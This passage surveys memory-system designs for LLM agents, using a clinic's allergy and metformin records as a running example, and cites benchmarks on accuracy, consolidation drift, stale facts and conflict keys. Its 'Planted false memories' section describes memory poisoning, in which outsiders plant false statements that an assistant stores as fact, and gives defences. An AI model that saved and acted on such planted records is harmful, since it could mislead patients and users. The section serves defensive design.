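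*MedMemoryBench* compares four of these designs on medical material. The researchers simulated a year of consultations for 20 patients with chronic diseases, about 100 sessions each, and licensed doctors checked the simulated consultations. The researchers fed the sessions to each system in order and stopped every ten sessions to ask questions, 1,939 in all. In a second condition, they added about 200 sessions per patient in which the patient asked general health questions or questions on behalf of relatives. GPT-5.1 wrote the answers.

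| Design | System | Correct, patient's own sessions | Correct, with added sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw transcript in the context | No memory system | 51.6% | 38.8% |
| Transcript passages, keyword search | BM25 | 34.7% | 28.9% |
| Transcript passages, vector index | Embedding search | 42.2% | 40.8% |
| Extracted facts, vector index | Mem0 | 39.2% | 35.8% |
| Knowledge graph | GraphRAG | 33.7% | 32.0% |
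| Self-edited block and archive | Letta | 51.2% | 41.6% |

None of these scores is good enough for a clinic. The raw transcript matched the best memory system on the patient's own sessions, even though the researchers capped the context at 128,000 tokens. By the end of the year, the context held only about an eighth of the full history, which ran to about a million tokens.

Letta's advantage was on open-ended questions that depend on the patient's particular constraints. With the added sessions, it answered 49.5% of these correctly, compared with 25.6% for the raw transcript. *MedMemoryBench* attributes much of Letta's success to the block that stays in the prompt. A clinic can copy that feature without adopting Letta by having the harness put the allergy list into every call about a patient.

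The ranking changes on general material. *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 memory systems on 11 datasets and found no overall winner. Zep, which builds a knowledge graph with dates, led on questions that span many chat sessions. The full history and a system that keeps the original turns alongside its notes did best on database tasks, where each step depends on the exact changes made before it. The medical test did not include the graph systems that did well here, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

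Better answers took more time. On an index of answer quality from 0 to 100, Zep and another graph system, Cognee, scored above 84 but took 155 and 117 seconds per question, including the time to build the memory. MemoryOS, which sorts records into tiers, scored 82 in 29 seconds, and the much simpler LightMem scored 48 in under 4. The slowest systems were those in which one new record triggers changes across much of the store.

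### A safety test with 27 wrong answers out of 87

Average accuracy hides the cases a clinic cares about most. *MedMemoryBench* therefore includes allergies, contraindications and other personal constraints in patients' histories, followed by questions whose usual textbook answer would be wrong for that patient. In one history, a patient with diabetes and a recorded sulfonamide allergy later needs advice on glimepiride, a chemically related drug. A good answer mentions the allergy and discusses whether it applies to glimepiride, instead of automatically ruling out the whole class.

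Letta, which had the best average among the systems designed for memory, correctly answered 60 (69%) of 87 safety-critical questions selected from five patients.

| Type of question | Correct |
|---|---|
| Contraindications | 8 of 12 |
| Choice of medication | 15 of 24 |
| Dose adjustment | 7 of 8 |
| Personal constraints | 7 of 12 |
| Emergencies that need prompt action | 12 of 17 |
| Over-the-counter drugs | 11 of 14 |

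The researchers warn that the test covers one system and five simulated patients, and doesn't establish how safe the system would be in a real clinic. With 87 questions, the system's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to 78%, given sampling error alone. The individual categories have too few questions to rank. The test also didn't compare the system with a doctor, another memory system or the same model without memory, so it can't show how many of the 27 errors were memory failures. The scoring may also have been too strict. In a separate check on open-ended questions, the judge model rejected 42% of the answers that human reviewers had accepted.

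Even with generous allowances, an assistant that gets a fifth or more of such questions wrong can't be the clinic's only protection. The clinic also can't rely on it to admit that it doesn't know, since about 80% of Letta's wrong answers across the whole benchmark were confident statements rather than admissions that the information was missing.

### When an existing record should be the store

The patient's chart already gives the clinic a keyed table of allergies, with rules about who may change it. If the assistant keeps its own copy, the copy can stop matching the chart, and the doctor won't know which one the assistant used. A bank's ledger, a law firm's case file and a software team's code repository are official records too. When an official record of a fact exists, the harness should read it each time the fact is needed. The memory store can then hold information that has no official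 record, such as the format a doctor likes for notes or how much of a batch of renewals is done.

*A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that work this way by translating a clinician's request into a database query. The translation adds a source of error, because a faulty query can select the wrong patients. One such system, TrustEHRAgent, estimates its confidence and declines to answer when that confidence is low. For something as predictable as an allergy check, the clinic can avoid generated queries by having a programmer write and test one query, which the harness then runs before every prescription call.

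The chart is less helpful when a fact exists only in a doctor's free-text notes. Xu and colleagues describe a system, Infherno, that converts such notes into FHIR, a standard format for health records, and checks the terms against medical vocabularies. They add that agents still have difficulty following such a complex format. A clinic could use such a tool to suggest allergies missing from the patient's list and have a nurse confirm each one before it is added.

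### What each component contributes

The operator has to decide how much a model should rewrite the facts that belong in a memory store before saving them. *Neuromem* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing one component at a time while conversations streamed into the store. It scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

The type of index made a large difference. One that combined keywords and vectors scored 0.411 after the first fifth of the conversations and 0.358 at the end, while a simple queue of recent messages fell from 0.169 to 0.094. Rewriting the dialogue as triples, such as "patient – allergic to – penicillin", lowered scores sharply. In one store, it cut the first-round score from 0.371 to 0.171 and made writing ten times slower. With a much stronger model, the score still fell from 0.389 to 0.163. Adding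 summaries quadrupled the writing time but left accuracy about the same.

Zhou, Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in LightMem. It scored 0.389 when it kept users' exact words and 0.156 when it stored summaries. Removing only filler words hardly changed the first score, but on a second dataset it reduced the share of answers containing the exact detail from 26% to 11%. In another system, MemOS, thorough extraction scored 0.05 on one dataset and light extraction scored 0.41, a gap so large that it may reflect a fault in that setup. On the other dataset, thorough extraction scored slightly better.

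These results favour adding structured fields alongside the original words instead of replacing them. The clinic's record can have separate fields for the drug and the reaction, so that a program can check them, and keep the nurse's sentence for a pharmacist to read.

The evidence on search is more mixed. In *Neuromem*, having a model reduce the question to keywords cut the score from 0.341 to 0.099, while splitting the question into parts lowered the score slightly and added two seconds. But when Zhou, Li and colleagues added a planning step before the search in a system called SimpleMem, the share of relevant evidence it found rose from 86% to 91%. Having the model then reflect on its plan did not help. Model size may explain the difference, because most of the *Neuromem* tests used a model with about a billion parameters, far smaller than an operator would normally choose.

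Returning more records helps up to a point. In the medical tests, LightMem's performance improved as the number of records rose from 2 to 10, then declined at 20. Both component studies rely heavily on LoCoMo, a flawed set of questions about long conversations (see the later discussion of testing).

### When a model keeps rewriting its own notes

Consolidation goes further than extraction because a model rewrites records already in the store into more general notes, often after every task. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of doing this over a long period.

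Their clearest experiment used ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. The researchers took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved every time without memory, then passed them through a consolidation loop one at a time, each with its correct solution attached so that the model had no wrong answers to learn from. Its accuracy fell from 100% to about 54%. (The abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, but the results in the body show that it is the success rate.) When the model instead wrote its notes from all 19 solutions in a single pass, accuracy stayed at 100%, even after 50 refresh rounds.

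Choosing puzzles with a perfect score exaggerates the drop, because accuracy can only fall. The researchers therefore ran a larger version ten times on 33 puzzles. Average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of consolidation and 38.5% after ten. The model solved every puzzle at least once in ten attempts without memory, but never solved 13 of them with the notes from the tenth round. The 20-point drop in average accuracy is probably the fairer measure of the damage.

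Stronger models with more freedom showed the same rise and decline. Four of them had full control of their own memory in the coding agent OpenCode and could inspect, revise or delete any note.

| Model | No memory | Peak | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Memory helped all four models at first. By the end, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 10 points below their no-memory baselines, GLM 5.2 was back where it had started, and Claude Sonnet 5 was still 8 points ahead. Part of each decline may be luck, because the highest of many scores tends to be a lucky one. That doesn't explain why two models ended below their baselines. However, the scores are all multiples of 2, which suggests a test of about 50 puzzles, so a 10-point drop would be only five puzzles.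 Newer models may do better.

Raw records of past attempts were a strong alternative to lessons written from them. In ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 54% of the time without memory and 90% with all its raw records in the context. Methods that turned the same records into lessons reached 58% to 85%. Across seven combinations of model and task, a method that kept individual records did best in five, and a lesson-writing method did best in two. On the puzzles, agents that could choose whether to keep, delete or consolidate records mostly kept them raw, and were about twice as accurate as agents that had to consolidate every time. Agents that could only keep or delete records did as well as those that could also consolidate them.

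To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the update process one by one. Normal consolidation scored 43.2%. Forbidding the model to edit existing notes raised this to 50.0%, and letting it delete notes but not edit them raised it to 64.0%. When it could only add notes and couldn't see the earlier ones, it scored 70.0%. Raw records scored 76.6%. So even the first summary loses some information, and each later edit adds errors, partly because the model builds on its earlier mistakes.

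In their notes, models merged puzzles that needed different methods, or left out the conditions under which a lesson applied. After many similar examples, they wrote notes that fitted those examples but failed on slight variations. In a simulated online shop, one faulty note led the agent to keep clicking to the next page instead of buying the product, and deleting only that note improved its results. In the clinic, a model could rewrite "halve metformin when kidney function falls below this level" as "halve metformin for older patients".

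There is still a case for consolidation, because raw records pile up without limit and a lesson can apply where no single past case matches. Zhang and colleagues accept this and recommend consolidating selectively. Their experiments concern lessons about how to do things, so they provide less evidence about simple facts such as allergies. For those facts, *Neuromem* found that letting a model merge and correct records after each write raised the score in one store from 0.341 to 0.342 and added two seconds. A simple rule that phased out old records did equally well in 61 milliseconds.

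If an operator does want general notes, the single-pass result suggests rebuilding them from the original records each time instead of editing the last version. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple argument for this. If each rewrite adds an error of at most ε, the total error after T rewrites can reach Tε. If the system returns to an unchangeable log of the original records every N rewrites, the error stays below about Nε, plus any error from the correction itself. With 400 rewrites and a correction every 20, the worst case falls from 400ε to about 20ε, plus the correction error.

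### Who may write, and what each record should carry

A model that can write anything to the store can also store its own mistakes, which later calls will treat as facts. The operator can limit this by setting different write permissions for different kinds of record. In the clinic, the assistant could save a doctor's formatting preferences by itself. It could propose an allergy entry, but only a nurse, doctor or pharmacist could add one. As with sending prescriptions, code should enforce this rule, in this case by restricting what the assistant's login can write.

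Each record also needs provenance. For the allergy, this might look as follows.

| Field | Example | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Patient 4471 | Keeping a daughter's allergy out of the patient's record |
| Content | Penicillin: hives | An automatic comparison with a proposed drug |
| Original words | "Came out in hives on penicillin, about 2019" | Checking what the model extracted |
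| Source and time | Nurse's interview, 12 March | Judging how reliable and recent it is |
| Confirmed by | The nurse's staff login | Telling a clinician's statement from a model's guess |
| Derived records | Summary of 2 April | Finding copies to correct or delete |

Lam and colleagues propose another check before any write. The system compares the new record, ΔM, with a protected set of core facts, M_core, and rejects the record if the two contradict each other (ΔM ∧ M_core ⊨ ⊥). This would stop the assistant from recording "no drug allergies" after a careless summary. It could also reject the correct new metformin dose in June because it contradicts the March dose, so the system needs separate rules for superseded facts. Lam and colleagues acknowledge this problem and also expect the checks to slow the system down. They haven't tested their proposed framework.

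### Keeping patients' records apart

A search by meaning does not automatically check whose records it returns. If all patients share one index, a query about penicillin may return whichever patients' notes match best. Lam and colleagues want the store to apply access rules inside the search, so that what the model receives never depends on similarity alone.

Their formula takes the K most similar records first and then removes those the user may not read. If K is five and 5,000 patients share an index, all five records could be other people's notes. The filter would then return nothing, which protects privacy but misses the patient's allergy. It is safer to select the patient's records first and search only within them. A separate index for each patient or client achieves the same thing and leaves less room for programming mistakes, but the operator has more indexes to maintain.

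Separate accounts solve only part of the problem, because one person's conversations can contain facts about several people. In the second *MedMemoryBench* condition, patients asked about their parents, spouses and children, and accuracy fell for every system. However, *MedMemoryBench* added general health questions at the same time and didn't measure the two effects separately. The table above includes a subject field because one account can hold facts about several people. A law firm has a similar problem when one client's file contains facts about the opposing party.

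### Deletion and audit logs

RAND's *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results* recommends disabling, encrypting or purging stored memory once it is no longer needed, which reduces what can leak or resurface in the wrong context. Xu and colleagues note that systems with access to patient data must comply with HIPAA in the United States and the GDPR in the European Union. The GDPR gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased, but a clinic may also be legally required to keep medical records for years. The operator therefore needs to set a retention period for each kind of record, and can usually delete the assistant's working notes much sooner than the patient's chart.

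An operator who deletes a record also has to delete everything made from it. A patient's allergy, for example, may exist as a transcript, an extracted fact, a vector, a line in a summary and a backup. If the record isn't linked to these copies, the operator has to search for them. A note that combines information from 40 patients may have to be rebuilt without that patient's data.

An audit log records who wrote, changed, read or deleted each entry, and which entries went into each call. Together with the saved text of each call, it lets the operator trace a missing allergy to the step that lost it. Lam and colleagues also use an append-only log of the original material to undo bad changes. Such a log conflicts with deletion requirements if it contains personal data. The operator can encrypt each patient's entries with a separate key and destroy the key when the data must be deleted. The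 audit log itself can store record numbers instead of medical details.

### Planted false memories

Some false records are deliberate. An outsider places a false statement in material the assistant will read, such as a web page or a document, and the assistant saves it as a fact. Weeks later, a search returns it in an unrelated task, with nothing to show that it came from a stranger. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes an analysis of this threat by the security company Forcepoint, with an example in which an assistant recommends a false "official" travel agent after a cancelled flight. In academic tests on three older models, attackers who could only send ordinary requests got false records into memory more than 95% of the time and changed later behaviour more than 70% of the time. A later paper noted that those tests used idealised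 conditions, so rates in real systems could be much lower.

Forcepoint bases its defences on provenance. The system stores each memory with its source, the type of source, whether a user confirmed it and a risk score. The score rises if the text is meant to set future behaviour or introduces an unfamiliar supplier or contact. The system gives payment instructions, bank details and security contacts extra scrutiny whatever their source. If a new entry contradicts an old one, the system holds the new one until a person confirms it.

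These measures make an attack harder but not impossible. Once a false record gets through, the model treats it like any other memory, and TechRadar cites research that found current defences weak. Write permissions are more reliable because they don't depend on recognising suspicious text. If nothing the assistant reads on the web or in an email can change the allergy list, even a convincing planted statement can't change it. The assistant may still read the false statement during the same call, so the final check on a prescription should use the chart.

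Staff have to spend time checking every held record. Suppose the clinic's assistant proposes 200 new records a day, the system holds 5% of them, and each check takes two minutes. Staff then spend 20 minutes a day on checks. If the system holds half of the records, the checks take more than three hours, and a nurse with 100 records to confirm may start approving them without reading them.

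## Retiring stored facts that are no longer true

The clinic's store holds two metformin records: 1,000 mg twice a day from March and 500 mg twice a day from June. The assistant can't tell from provenance alone which to use in September, because authorised staff confirmed both records and both were correct at the time. The system needs a way to retire the March record, which an ordinary search can't do.

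### Why a search returns the old dose

In a vector search, "Renew this patient's metformin" matches both records about equally well, because both name the drug and the query doesn't mention a dose. Small differences in wording then determine which ranks first. If the March note contains "metformin renewed" and the June note is about kidney function, the outdated March note may well rank higher.

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested search methods on 468 questions about real facts that have changed, such as which team a cyclist rides for. Vector search put an outdated version first 53.0% of the time, and keyword search 59.2%.

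Sorting the top two results by date raised the share of questions with the current fact in first place from 46.4% to 92.5%, but it did not reliably improve the models' answers. A harness normally gives the model several records, and these still included the old version. When the records showed no dates, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy fell from 55.8% to 32.9% after the sort. GLM-4.6's rose slightly, from 61.1% to 67.7%.

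Murshed then compared two stores that ranked the same current fact first for every question. One had kept the old versions, which filled the lower ranks, and the other had removed them. Qwen2.5 answered 32.7% of the questions correctly with the old versions present and 98.3% without them, while GLM-4.6 answered 68.4% and 97.9%. Showing the year next to each fact almost eliminated the difference, so an operator who can't yet retire old records should at least keep their dates in the context.

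An outdated record can lead a model to answer incorrectly even when it also has the current one. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave models four numbered statements, including the latest version of a fact, and told them that higher numbers replace lower ones. They then replaced one unrelated statement with an obsolete version of the fact. Accuracy fell from 100% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and to 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. The updates were invented, and many contradicted what the models had learned in training, such as one that credited *The Marriage of Figaro* to Thomas Kyd. Some of the errors may therefore come from models relying on their training instead of the statements. This would matter less for a fact like a patient's dose, which a model wouldn't have learned in training.

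### Conflict keys and revoked records

Before a store can retire the March dose, it has to recognise that the June record is about the same thing. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, do this by giving every record a key and a value. The key identifies what the record is about, such as "patient 4471, metformin, prescribed dose". The value is the current claim, such as "1,000 mg twice a day". Two records conflict when their keys match and their values are incompatible:

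conflict(x₁, x₂) = 1 if k₁ = k₂ and v₁ ≠ v₂, and 0 otherwise

Each record also has a state. A hypothesis is a candidate that needs more evidence, an active record can appear in search results, and a revoked record stays in an archive where staff can inspect it but ordinary searches can't find it.

TEPA counts the observations that support an active record (s) and those that contradict it (f), and estimates the chance that it still holds:

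q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

It revokes the record if q falls below 0.3 after at least five observations, or if there are at least three recent outcomes for that key and fewer than 34% support the record. A new value becomes a candidate after three supporting observations and becomes active once q reaches 0.6. With three supporting observations and none against, q is 4/5, or 0.8.

The check on recent outcomes keeps an outdated fact from staying in memory just because it was confirmed many times in the past. A record with 20 confirmations would need 49 contradictions before q fell below 0.3, but the recent check needs only a short run of contradictions.

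This gradual approach suits facts that an agent infers from results, such as which tool works on a certain type of file. It would be wrong for the metformin, because the doctor's June order is authoritative the first time the system sees it and the clinic can't wait for two more. When a trusted source states the new value, replacing the old value under the same key is enough. On a test of directly stated facts, TEPA and a simple rule that keeps the latest value both scored 0.890, while a store that kept everything active scored 0.583.

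Finding the right key is harder in ordinary prose. In one of Murshed's tests, the first statement about a person or team used the full name and later ones used a short form. A store that matched exact names put the current fact first only 16.9% of the time, compared with 97.2% when every statement used the full name. Matching similar spellings raised the figure to 71.4%, and matching the question the same way raised it to 83.1%. Notes about the clinic's patient might likewise call one drug "metformin", "Glucophage" (a brand name) or "the diabetes tablets", but the clinic can avoid most of the problem by building the key from the patient number and a standard drug code.

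The operator must also decide which keys can hold several values at once. If "allergies" could hold only one, recording a sulfonamide allergy in June would revoke the penicillin allergy recorded in March.

### When memory is worse than no memory

Zhou and colleagues derive a condition under which an operator would do better to switch the memory off. Let e₀ be the error rate with no memory, and let b be the reduction in errors from stored facts that are still current. Let ξ be the probability that the search shows the model a stale fact, and η the probability that the model follows a stale fact it sees. The model then gives a stale answer in a share ξη of cases, and its error rate is

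e = e₀ − b + ξη

This is higher than e₀ whenever ξη > b.

If ξ is 0.6, η is 0.5 and b is 0.2, then ξη is 0.30 and the error rate is 10 percentage points higher than with no memory. An assistant that is wrong in 40% of cases without memory would be wrong in 20% with only current facts and in 50% with the stale ones added. To return to the error rate without memory, the operator has to reduce ξ to 0.4 or η to one third. Retiring old records lowers ξ, and clear dates and labels can lower η.

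The formula assumes that the model would have answered correctly without the stale fact. If it would have been wrong anyway, the stale fact adds less harm. The formula also counts all errors equally, which a clinic shouldn't do. Suppose that in every 100 requests, memory prevents 20 clerical slips and causes one dangerous prescription. Then ξη is only 0.01, far below b. But with the weights used earlier, 1 for a slip and 100 for a dangerous prescription, memory prevents 20 points of harm and causes 100.

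To produce this situation, Zhou and colleagues simulated an agent that learns which tool to use for each kind of task. Each run had four phases of 40 tasks. In the reversal phase, the tool that had worked stopped working without warning. They repeated the test with programs that processed real files. The table shows success rates during the reversal, averaged over 50 runs.

| Memory | Simulated tools | Real files |
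|---|---|---|
| None | 0.309 | 0.298 |
| Append-only (everything stays active) | 0.210 | 0.203 |
| Clear the memory after a failure | 0.796 | 0.771 |
| TEPA | 0.950 | 0.950 |

The append-only store did worse than no memory. TEPA's score of 0.950 means it failed about two of 40 tasks, mostly before enough contradictions had accumulated for it to revoke the old record. The rule that keeps the latest value also scored only 0.210 with simulated tools, because it saved only successful attempts and so kept the old tool in memory until another one happened to work.

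These results provide little evidence about how language models behave, because deterministic programs chose and carried out the actions. The test therefore measures what the store makes available, and η depends on how those programs were written. The keys were also free of errors. When the researchers corrupted 5% of them, TEPA's score fell to 0.908, and when they corrupted 20%, to 0.777.

Retiring stale facts also doesn't guarantee that the remaining memory is useful. In a third test, on changing user preferences, a version of TEPA that tries out new records before activating them scored 0.910 over all phases. This was statistically indistinguishable from the score with no memory. On questions that require several linked facts, TEPA scored 0.040.

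### A misleading date

Language models often follow stale facts, and the trigger depends on the model. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) tested four Qwen3 models on 300 scenarios, each with three possible actions. In half of the scenarios, the Benefit suite, the model needs a stored fact to complete the task, such as the user's usual airline. In the other half, the Safety suite, the prompt always includes the correct value from an authoritative source, but a stored note may contradict it. For example, a calendar lists the meeting in Room B, while the note puts it in Room A.

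In the Benefit suite, the models had only a stale fact to rely on and followed it 92–100% of the time. When the memory held both the old and the current value, the two smaller models chose the old value half the time, but the two larger models almost never did.

In the Safety suite, the 0.6-billion-parameter model followed a plainly outdated note in 19% of cases, and the other three never did. The researchers then made the note look more and more credible, mainly by making it appear recent. At the strongest setting, the models, from smallest to largest, followed it in 63%, 72%, 93% and 100% of cases. A separate experiment tested every combination of the note's label, date, source and position. Averaged over the other three features, dating the old note later than the correct entry raised the rate at which it was followed by 56 percentage points for the largest model and 26 for the smallest.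 A difference of one day was enough. The larger models read the dates more accurately, which may be why a false date misled them more.

A clinic could create a misleading date by accident. If a background job rewrites the March note in July and stamps the new version with July's date, the 1,000 mg dose will appear more recent than the June reduction. Any program that rewrites or copies a record should therefore keep the date when the fact was established.

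Hu and Ramachandran also compared three ways of presenting the same conflict.

| Model size (parameters) | Both facts, unlabelled | Both facts, with source and date | Conflict resolved beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 49% | 79% | 95% |
| 1.7 billion | 43% | 72% | 100% |
| 4 billion | 37% | 90% | 100% |
| 8 billion | 41% | 95% | 100% |

Labels helped every model, but removing the stale fact beforehand worked better. The last column shows a best case, because the researchers already knew which fact to remove. Telling the models to prefer the newest authoritative source had little effect, and in some settings it made them follow the stale fact more often.

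All of these models are small, and an operator would normally choose a far larger one for clinical work. Llama models of up to 8 billion parameters showed similar effects from misleading dates, but we can't predict from these results how Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra would respond. The larger Qwen models handled plain stale notes better but false dates worse, so performance didn't consistently improve or decline with size. An operator could run the same comparison on its own model with a few dozen invented patients.

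### Facts that become false by implication

The two metformin records at least contradict each other openly. Suppose the store also has a March note saying the patient can take ibuprofen for knee pain. The June record of declining kidney function doesn't mention ibuprofen, but it makes that advice unsafe. A program that compares values under matching keys would miss this conflict.

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, tested this kind of change on larger models. They wrote 400 scenarios and hid the relevant conversations in histories of up to 150,000 tokens. In half of the scenarios, the new information concerns the same fact as the old, as when a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities in a new Portland apartment. In the other half, a change in one fact undermines a different one, as when a user who cycles to work breaks a leg.

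Each scenario has three questions. One asks directly whether the old fact still holds, another assumes it does, and the third asks for help with something that depends on the new situation. The table gives results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the nine language models tested.

| Type of question | Same fact | Related fact |
|---|---|---|
| "Does the user still cycle to work?" | 92% | 69% |
| "Since the user cycles every day, plan the bike's maintenance" | 30% | 14% |
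| "Suggest a commute for this week" | 71% | 55% |

Its overall score was 55.2%. Qwen3.5-27B came second with 31.3%, and GPT-5.4 scored 15.7%. Newer models may do better.

The low scores in the middle row matter most for the clinic. A doctor in a hurry might write, "Renew the metformin, 1,000 mg twice a day as before." A model that would give the correct current dose if asked for it may still accept the one in the request. The harness can guard against this by comparing any dose in a request with the chart.

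Some of the benchmark's answers are debatable. In one example, a user who had grown used to life in Portland reports relentless dry heat and a bark scorpion in a boot. The expected conclusion is that the user has moved away, but the user could also be on holiday. It would be more useful for the assistant to ask than to quietly change the address.

Ordinary memory systems rarely marked old records that new information had made outdated. When the new information arrived, LightMem, the best of the five existing systems tested, ranked the old record among its top three matches in 60.5% of cases, but it marked only 3.3% of those old records as needing an update.

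Chao and colleagues built an alternative, CUPMem. When new information arrives, a model searches for older records it might affect, including records on other subjects, and keeps, retires or replaces each one, or marks its current value as unknown. With GPT-4o-mini, this raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Scores on questions that assumed the old fact rose from zero to 78% (same fact) and 75% (related fact). On requests that depended on the new situation, CUPMem scored only 32% and 43%, below Gemini 3.1 Pro without any memory system. It also transferred poorly, coming last of eight memory systems on MedMemoryBench in later tests by other researchers.

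The alternative to searching for affected records is to keep track of what depends on what. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, link each record to the ones that rely on it, an idea that goes back to the truth maintenance systems of the 1970s. When new evidence replaces a record, a program follows the links and assigns one of four states:

- Active: the record can support current decisions.
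- Needs verification: something the record depended on has changed.
- Historical only: the record is mainly useful for questions about the past.
- Superseded: a newer record has replaced this one.

In the clinic, the ibuprofen note would link to the March kidney result. When the June result arrived, it would supersede the March one, and the ibuprofen note would need verification. The allergy has no such link, so it would stay active.

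PACMI answered 99% of 300 questions correctly, compared with 90% for the strongest alternative. This gain seems to come mostly from a separate step that checks whether the question assumes an outdated fact. Without that step, PACMI made 50 errors instead of 3 on the 100 questions of this kind. Turning off propagation along links increased errors on all 300 questions from 3 to 11, which was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057). Each case had only six earlier records, so the model usually saw the new evidence even without propagation.

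The researchers also supplied the links by hand. In real use, someone or something would have to notice in March that the ibuprofen advice depends on the kidneys, and the test doesn't measure how well a model would do that. Links between a record and the notes a program writes from it are the simplest to collect, because the program can log which records it used. With its checks, PACMI needed 400 extra model calls over the test, compared with 100 for the other systems that update their records.

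### Clinical stores that record when a fact applies

Outdated evidence is a leading cause of errors with real patient records too. For *MedCache*, Chan, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote 188 multiple-choice questions about 91 hospital patients whose records covered 5.8 years on average. In seven of the eight systems they examined, outdated evidence caused more errors than missed or invented evidence. One question was about a patient's latest partial thromboplastin time, a measure of how quickly blood clots. The correct answer was 38.6 seconds, but three systems gave 102.8 seconds, an earlier result from the same hospital stay.

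MedCache gives each fact a validity interval, along with its source, the time of the event and the time when the information became available. A fact applies at time t if

start ≤ t < end

If the June visit was on the 5th, the 1,000 mg dose would apply from 12 March until 5 June, and the 500 mg dose from 5 June with no end date yet. A query for September would return only the 500 mg dose, and one for April would return the 1,000 mg dose, which helps a doctor check what the patient was taking when a side effect began.

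In a test of its components, the full system answered 92.0% of the questions correctly. Without the validity step, it answered 84.0% correctly. The loss was concentrated in the 46 questions that combine information from different dates, where accuracy fell from 93.5% to 71.7%, a difference of about ten questions. Removing the component that decides which specialty's records to read lowered overall accuracy more, to 76.6%.

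In another test, the researchers added up to 20 outdated lab results and 100 irrelevant facts to the records. The validity step kept the right fact available for every question, and accuracy stayed at 70.8% however much they added. The system therefore got almost three in ten answers wrong even with the right fact available.

*Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (Haghifam, Rajabi and colleagues, 2026) describes STAM, a system that records changes in a patient's state. It keeps the patient's current condition in one store and the history in another. When an insulin dose goes up, a model moves the old dose to the history store, with the reason for the change and a link to the new dose. To find the records a change affects, STAM combines a similarity search with links such as "treatment for" and "monitoring for". Stopping a drug can then prompt a review of the blood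 tests that monitored it.

On MedMemoryBench, STAM found 53.9% of the cases in which a newer record replaced an older one, with a false-archiving rate of 7.6%. A fixed rule that treated everything except one-off events as replaceable found 28.6%, with a false-archiving rate of 17.6%. STAM still missed nearly half of the replacements, but the model making these decisions had only 1.7 billion parameters, so a stronger one might find more.

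Better record-keeping improved answers only slightly. STAM scored 0.8 to 3.2 points higher than an append-only store on four clinical benchmarks. On three of the four, GPT-5 answered better when given as much of the raw record as would fit than when using STAM. On MedMemoryBench, it scored 63.2% with the raw record and 52.9% with STAM. It reached 63.8% when shown everything STAM had stored, so most of the gap came from showing it too few records. A strong model with a large context can evidently work out much of the patient's current state by itself.

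### Who should settle a conflict

An operator can leave the choice between two conflicting records to the model, write fixed rules in code, or go back to the source.

| Who decides | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Extra tokens, or a model call for each new record | It follows a stale fact or retires a valid one |
| Fixed rules in code | Programming time and clean keys; almost nothing to run | The newest record is wrong, or two records are both valid |
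| The source | A database query, or a few minutes of someone's time | The source is unavailable or also out of date |

Using a model to decide is the most flexible approach, because a model can infer that declining kidney function affects the advice on ibuprofen. But decisions vary between models, and a mistake can destroy a good record. Murshed tested this approach with ERASE, a method in which a model reviews the five stored facts closest to each new one and keeps, rewrites or deletes them. With GLM-4.6, the search ranked the current fact first for 95.3% of the questions. With Qwen2.5-14B, it did so for 85.3%, and for 13.3% of the facts it returned no version at all. The smaller model had deleted facts about people and organisations that the new statement didn't mention.

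Fixed rules are fast and predictable. At a million updates, TEPA took about half a millisecond per thousand updates and well under a microsecond to look up a key. A pharmacist can read the rule and a programmer can test it. STAM's results are weaker evidence against fixed rules than they seem, because the rule tested there was very broad and worked on facts a model had extracted from text. When keys were exact and values were stated directly, simply keeping the latest value worked as well as TEPA.

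The most common rule is to use the newest record, but this can fail in several ways. Suppose a hospital letter written in April lists metformin at 1,000 mg, but reaches the clinic in August, after the dose has changed. A rule that goes by when each record was saved would restore the old dose. Comparing the dates on which the facts applied would prevent this.

That fix fails if the hospital writes a letter in September and copies its medication list from an old file, because the letter is then the newest record by either date. A rule could rank sources before dates. *Not All Memories Are Equal* (2026) describes a fixed order that puts shared team records before individual ones, then valid records before outdated ones, and then newer records before older ones. *LatticeMind* (2026) uses code to catch mechanical conflicts, compares the strength of the evidence before its date, and uses a model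 only if there is still a tie. In the clinic, the doctor's own order would outrank the copied list. But if the hospital really had changed the dose, this rule would keep the wrong one.

Some facts that appear to conflict are both true, so neither should be retired. If the patient says in September that they still take 1,000 mg twice a day, the prescription is still 500 mg, but the doctor urgently needs to know about the difference. The store should keep the prescribed dose and the dose taken under separate keys. Similarly, a new drug may add to a treatment instead of replacing it.

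Rechecking the source is quick when the fact is in the chart, as the prescribed dose is. Asking a person takes longer, but it is the only way to settle some conflicts. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) tests models on cases where the stored evidence supports no single answer, and counts asking for the missing information as part of a good response. *Memanto* (2026) describes a store that holds back a contradictory record until the agent chooses to replace the old one, keep it, or save both with a flag for human review. The clinic would have to require the last option for doses, since the other two leave the decision to the model.

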